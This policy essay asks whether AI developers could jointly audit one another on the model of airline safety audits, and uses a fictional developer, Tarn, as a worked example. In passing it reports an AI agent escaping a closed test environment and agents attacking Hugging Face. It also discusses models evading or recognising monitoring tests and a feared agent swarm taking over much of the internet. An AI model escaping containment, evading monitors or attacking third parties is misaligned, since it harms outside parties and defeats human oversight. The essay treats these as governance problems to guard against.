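Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must test those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to hire an outside auditor. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for independent evaluators to examine such models. The code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine developers. METR provides technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office.

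American state laws depend more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

Laws of this kind may discourage firm promises, because a company that faces a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write looser ones. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules, requires external review of the company's Risk Reports only "in certain circumstances". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy contains no hard commitments and wonders whether Anthropic left them out to avoid violating the state laws, though this is speculation.

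At the federal level, the developers' commitment to outside assessment is not legally binding. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of keeping that pledge. A company can apparently satisfy the pledge while choosing its own assessor and negotiating the scope of the assessment.

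## Whether AI developers could run such a scheme

Competing companies have agreed to a common safety check at least once, in the airline audit, and its history suggests why. This doesn't prove that AI developers would do the same. Most differences between an airliner and a language model are irrelevant here, but a difference matters if it removes something that made the audit work, such as partners who wanted proof of safety.

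There is good evidence that business partners and the threat of expulsion got airlines to take the audit, but much weaker evidence that the audit prevents accidents. Aviation is therefore a better guide to whether AI developers would join a scheme than to whether it would make their models safer. American nuclear operators and accountants have also tried to police themselves, and their experience helps show which conditions such a scheme needs and which were particular to airlines.

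### Standards to check against

AI developers have far fewer existing rules and standards to borrow from than IATA did. IATA's task forces could draw on ICAO's rules and on the standards US airlines already used for their partners, and it still took about two and a half years to get from an advisory group to a first audit.

AI developers are closer to having some kinds of standards than others. A developer could accept a rule today that a person must review every alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours, and an auditor with access to the logs could check compliance. An auditor couldn't verify a rule that a model must never try to evade its monitors, because nobody has a reliable test for that. Most airline standards are like the first rule. For example, auditors confirm that pilots took a course and don't have to establish that those pilots will never crash.

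A developers' scheme could start the same way, but its rules would have less evidence behind them. Decades of accident investigations connect pilot training to crashes, while the link between an AI company's procedures and a future disaster rests mostly on argument. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", which seems most likely where nobody knows which requirements matter. A shared record of incidents would help identify them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents.

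### Who would want the proof

Airlines needed to know about one another's safety because they sold seats on one another's flights. AI developers mostly compete for the same customers. The closest equivalent to a code-share is in cloud computing, where Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models alongside their own. Either company could refuse to sell a model whose developer had no current audit, much as the airline alliances refused members without one. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so enforcing the rule against those developers could cost them a lot of money.

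An AI developer's rivals may want the proof an audit provides more than its partners do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment. A company will slow down more readily if it knows that its competitors are slowing down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

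An audit to check whether AI developers were keeping an agreement to slow down would resemble an arms treaty inspection more than a code-share check. A developer that secretly broke the agreement might take the lead in the industry, so auditors would have to look for deliberate concealment. The airline audit is poorly designed for that because visits are arranged months ahead and last about a week. Brundage and colleagues don't think auditors of AI companies can rule out serious deception yet.

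Companies that are not partners can also have a reason to check one another. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO's teams inspect and rate each plant. Operators see how they compare with one another, but the ratings are not public. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* suggests that its findings about airlines may extend to nuclear power because of this shared risk.

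Amodei wants AI companies to think the same way. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. So far investors don't seem to have punished the industry much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in late September, during what he calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. A worse incident might change investors' behavior, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but a scheme that depended on this would start only after a disaster.

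### Membership worth keeping

A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose little. The Forum helps developers share information about threats and weaknesses, so an expelled developer would stop receiving that information, but the remaining members would also lose whatever it used to tell them. The 21 airlines that left IATA together carried less than 1 per cent of traffic, whereas one frontier developer could be a tenth of an association's membership and a much larger share of the industry.

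The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may have more influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary and lists its four layers as controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The risk of annoying the president may be a good reason for a company to stay in. But that pressure depends on one administration's priorities, and it doesn't settle what auditors should check.

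Developers also compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He gives no figures and benefits from telling the story this way, but the idea is plausible. A public list of audited developers would give candidates a way to compare employers.

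The law could directly make membership valuable. American stockbrokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine or expel them, so losing membership can put a broker out of business. The government's Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest milder pressure through government purchasing and insurance. If a defence ministry bought models only from audited developers, a developer would have a reason to stay on the list even if its rivals didn't care.

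### Auditors, and a state behind them

A typical airline audit takes about 20 auditor-days. METR's team at Anthropic has six members with continuing access, so it could do that much work in less than a week. If each of ten developers had a team of six, the scheme would need 60 people who understand how companies train and monitor frontier models. The developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more.

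The airline industry can draw auditors from a large pool of retired and serving pilots and engineers. The pool in AI is small, and strict independence rules would shrink it further, since many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme, and consortia for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has. Both would help, but new auditors need audits to learn from, and there have been few in AI.

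Weaker government oversight is a more serious gap. A state can withdraw an airline's operator certificate regardless of IATA's view, but no frontier developer needs an equivalent licence to train a model. The European Commission can evaluate models and fine developers, but in the United States much of the federal effort is voluntary and, at least in its first months, was secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the White House had agreed a voluntary framework with the leading companies and was not publishing it, which annoyed smaller developers. In a coalition letter a month later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signers urged the president to release it. An industry audit can hardly add to the government's checks if outsiders don't know what those checks are.

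Government inspections may also make companies more honest with one another. In a 2008 study cited by Mills, Short and Toffel found that companies often disclosed their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency after recent inspections or enforcement. AI developers without that pressure may keep more from their auditors.

### An imagined audit

Tarn, a fictional developer, uses AI agents to write most of its code. It belongs to an association that has copied IOSA's rules as closely as it can. One of the association's standards requires members to monitor every agent that can change training code and to have a person review each alert within 24 hours.

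While preparing for the audit, Tarn compares its practices with the standards and discovers that one research team has been running agents on computers that nobody connected to the monitoring system. It connects them before the auditors arrive. Anthropic has already found a missed incident in a similar way, while collecting records for METR.

The auditors sample alerts from the past three months and find that staff handled weekday alerts on time but often left weekend alerts until Monday. Tarn has documented the standard but not fully implemented it, so the auditors record a Finding. So far, the audit of a developer works much like the audit of an airline.

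The audit is harder when it has to establish whether the monitoring would catch an agent that was trying to hide. Auditors can plant suspicious behaviour and see whether an alert appears, but a capable model may recognise the test, and it may use tricks that the auditors haven't thought of. By contrast, an airline's training records stay the same when an auditor reads them. The auditors can report which tricks the monitoring caught, but they can't honestly certify that it would catch others.

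Tarn now has 45 days to agree on a plan. It traces the weekend delays to a rota that nobody updated after the number of agents tripled, and it hires more reviewers. This correction should outlast any particular model. A Finding about one model's behaviour might be out of date before it is closed, because an airline in its first audit has up to a year to close its Findings, and Tarn could replace the model twice in that time.

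Registration for 24 months makes even less sense. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, it would fall by 0.31 in 24 months, which would have taken about fourteen years at the old pace. The faster trend covers less than a year at one company, so it may not last. Still, an auditor should not assume that a developer's models will be much the same in two years. The association could keep a regular audit for slow-moving matters such as staffing and management, and require a new review whenever Tarn trains a much more capable model or has a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination.

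Finally, suppose Tarn refuses to hire the reviewers because a competitor is about to release a better model, and the association threatens to expel it. Tarn would lose its place on the list and some shared information, but its agents would keep running and most of its customers would probably stay. Its lawyers might argue that its competitors were using safety rules to damage it. An airline in this position would have to consider its alliance partners and a government that could ground it. Tarn can ignore expulsion unless a cloud provider, an insurer, a large customer or a regulator has agreed to act on it.

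### Why accident counts could not settle it

Suppose a scheme covers ten developers, and each has a serious incident once every five years on average. Together they would have two incidents a year, or six in the three years before the scheme begins. If the scheme halves the rate, the expected number in the following three years is three.

A fall from six incidents to three would prove very little. If the true rate had not changed and six incidents were still expected, three or fewer would occur about 15 per cent of the time. That figure is too low because it treats the old rate as known, although researchers would have only six incidents from which to estimate it. If nine incidents fall at random into two equal periods, the later period gets three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

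The method used for airline accident rates shows how long researchers would have to wait. With *a* incidents before the scheme and *b* after it, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the rates excludes "no change" only if

ln(*a*/*b*) > 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

If the rate halves, both sides equal about 0.69 when *a* is 24 and *b* is 12. If there were two incidents a year before the scheme, reaching those counts would take twelve years of records before it starts and twelve years after. Even then, a real halving would go undetected about half the time. Registered airlines had 262 accidents in ten years, yet it is still unclear how much of their advantage comes from the audit.

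Catastrophe rates are harder still to estimate. Suppose ten audited developers go five years without a catastrophe. If the true rate were three among them every five years, they would still have a clean record about 5 per cent of the time. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates of about three or more in five years, which would be appalling.

These calculations also assume that incidents are independent and that everyone counts them the same way. If several developers use the same flawed training method, they may all have the same kind of accident at about the same time. A developer that searches its records more thoroughly will tend to report more incidents, so an audit that encourages thorough searching could make its members look worse. Aviation accident rates can be calculated per flight, but AI has no obvious equivalent unit, since a short chat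 and a week of unsupervised work by an AI agent involve very different risks.

A scheme could still measure how well its auditors find problems. A developer could train a model with a known fault, or switch off part of its monitoring, without telling the auditors, and see whether they notice. Two teams could also audit the same company separately and compare their findings. Either method could show in months, rather than decades, that an audit misses things, though neither would show that audits prevent disasters.

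### What developers have proposed

The leading developers have mostly proposed common limits and outside evaluators rather than an association that audits its members. Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, each developer would first give outside evaluators lasting access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, after which their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slow frontier development. Neither his plan nor that of Brundage and colleagues puts an association of developers in charge of the audit.

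OpenAI has concentrated on what to measure. In late November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the average of −ln *p*ᵢ over the text is the model's loss, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the piece that came next a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

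Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based partly on this score. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor what its models do.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into a broader commitment on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes's commentary of the same title (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a movable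 limit can still hold a company back for a while, but auditors will have nothing to check until the proposal specifies a limit, who checks compliance and the penalty for breaking the rules.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only a model's initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant, so a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable.

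Tarn could exploit that gap without lying. It could stop its initial training just short of the limit and spend the money it saved on reinforcement learning. Its score would stay within the rules while its agents became much better at breaking into computers. The measure still has some merit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

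OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so it can't share the test with competitors without giving away its code. Comparing companies would require a common text that none of them had trained on, and someone other than a developer to keep it secret and run the test. An independent auditor could do that now, without first settling the harder question of how to tell whether a model is safe.

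Two fiercely competing AI developers published sensitive figures within about two weeks of each other and argued about them in public. That is more than IATA had when many of its members wouldn't book an audit. But it is much easier for a developer to share a measurement than to stop when it reaches a limit.

### The arguments on each side

Speed is one argument for a developers' scheme. METR's team started work at Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised it access, far faster than a legislature usually passes a law. The airline precedent is less encouraging, because IATA took more than eight years to get from its advisory group to having all its members registered. A scheme with only ten or so companies could grow faster, but one determined holdout would matter more.

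Expertise is a better argument. Outsiders have often needed internal records to judge a developer's claims, and Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary skill and agility. Governments could probably hire the same experts in time if they paid enough, but the European Commission already gets technical help from METR, and developers will train more models before most governments have built a team.

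A common audit would also save some repeated work, though less than it saved airlines, because AI developers don't inspect one another. If a total of eight governments and large customers each wanted to assess ten developers, one shared audit could replace up to 80 assessments with ten. Regulators could then adopt the parts that worked, as the FAA did when it accepted IOSA less than a year after the first audit. Most AI regulators would first have to write their own standards, however, whereas the FAA already had standards to compare with IATA's.

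The most obvious worry is that a few rivals would be judging one another. In an association of ten, everyone knows which company a new rule would hurt. Large American accounting firms used to review one another's work, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review shortly before Andersen collapsed over its audits of Enron. In 2002 Congress created the public oversight board that Brundage and colleagues now take as a model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was in the lead. A limit that stopped every company where it stood would preserve the leader's advantage, so companies that want to catch up have reason to be suspicious, even though the leader arguably also gives up the most by slowing down.

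Competition law generally allows rivals to agree on safety standards, but is much more hostile to agreements that hold back products or exclude a competitor. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An audit of how quickly staff review alerts should need little special protection, while an agreement not to train a better model until next year might need a lot. Such an agreement could also reduce competition, which OpenAI itself says helps to prevent a concentration of power.

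With permission, airlines can read one another's audit reports to learn about their partners. But competitors could learn from an AI developer's report how to train a better model. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing perplexity scores gave OpenAI's rivals a clearer picture of its position. This is a good reason to keep reports from rivals, but not from the state. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. If regulators don't get them, an official responsible for an AI company could end up like the FAA inspector at Colgan Air, who had not seen the audits of the airline he supervised.

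Methods for auditing AI developers are still too uncertain to support certification, but auditors will improve only by doing audits. That is a reason to begin audits before issuing certificates. An auditor could publish the tests it ran and the questions it couldn't answer, without putting the developer on a registry that the public would read as a list of safe companies.

The harm may also fall on people outside the industry. An airline that crashes loses its own passengers, crew and aircraft, so it shares much of the public's interest in safety. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not asked them to do anything. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No developer could pay for all of that, so developers would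 probably choose less caution than the public would want. Outsiders on the scheme's board could push for more caution, and insurers might too if they had to cover part of the loss.

Governments might also treat the scheme as a reason to delay regulation. Recent events support this worry. Basu describes the White House accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent failures, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In the companies' defence, the accord leaves room for later laws, and Amodei has since published an outline of one. A list of audited developers would still give a government that wanted to avoid regulating AI a particularly convenient excuse, though it could probably find another.

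### The choices that matter most

Whether AI developers could run such a scheme depends largely on what it would certify. Auditors could check today whether a developer monitors its agents, investigates incidents and follows its own safety rules. They couldn't reliably certify that its most capable model is safe, so a scheme that promised this would give false comfort. A scheme limited to checking the developer's practices would leave out much of what people fear.

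Developers could fund the scheme without controlling it by each paying a fixed levy to a separate body, which would choose the auditors and decide what to publish. Most of its board members would come from outside the industry. IATA answers to the airlines it audits, and that arrangement would be much riskier in an AI scheme with ten members than it is in IATA, which has several hundred.

Regulators should automatically receive the full audit report, including Findings that the developer has corrected, so that they can see whether the same fault recurs. Making this a condition of joining the scheme would avoid negotiating access to each report. It would also give regulators a reason to hire people who can understand the reports. Developers would want protection against leaks, and perhaps against fines for faults they disclosed themselves. A government could grant these protections in return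 for the reports.

The association would also have to decide in advance what happens when its largest member fails an audit. Cloud providers and government buyers could require registration in their contracts, so that a developer that lost it would risk losing those contracts without its competitors having to vote on a penalty. This would be too slow for a model that might do catastrophic harm, because a contract can take months to end. Only the developer or a state with legal power over it could stop the model the same day.
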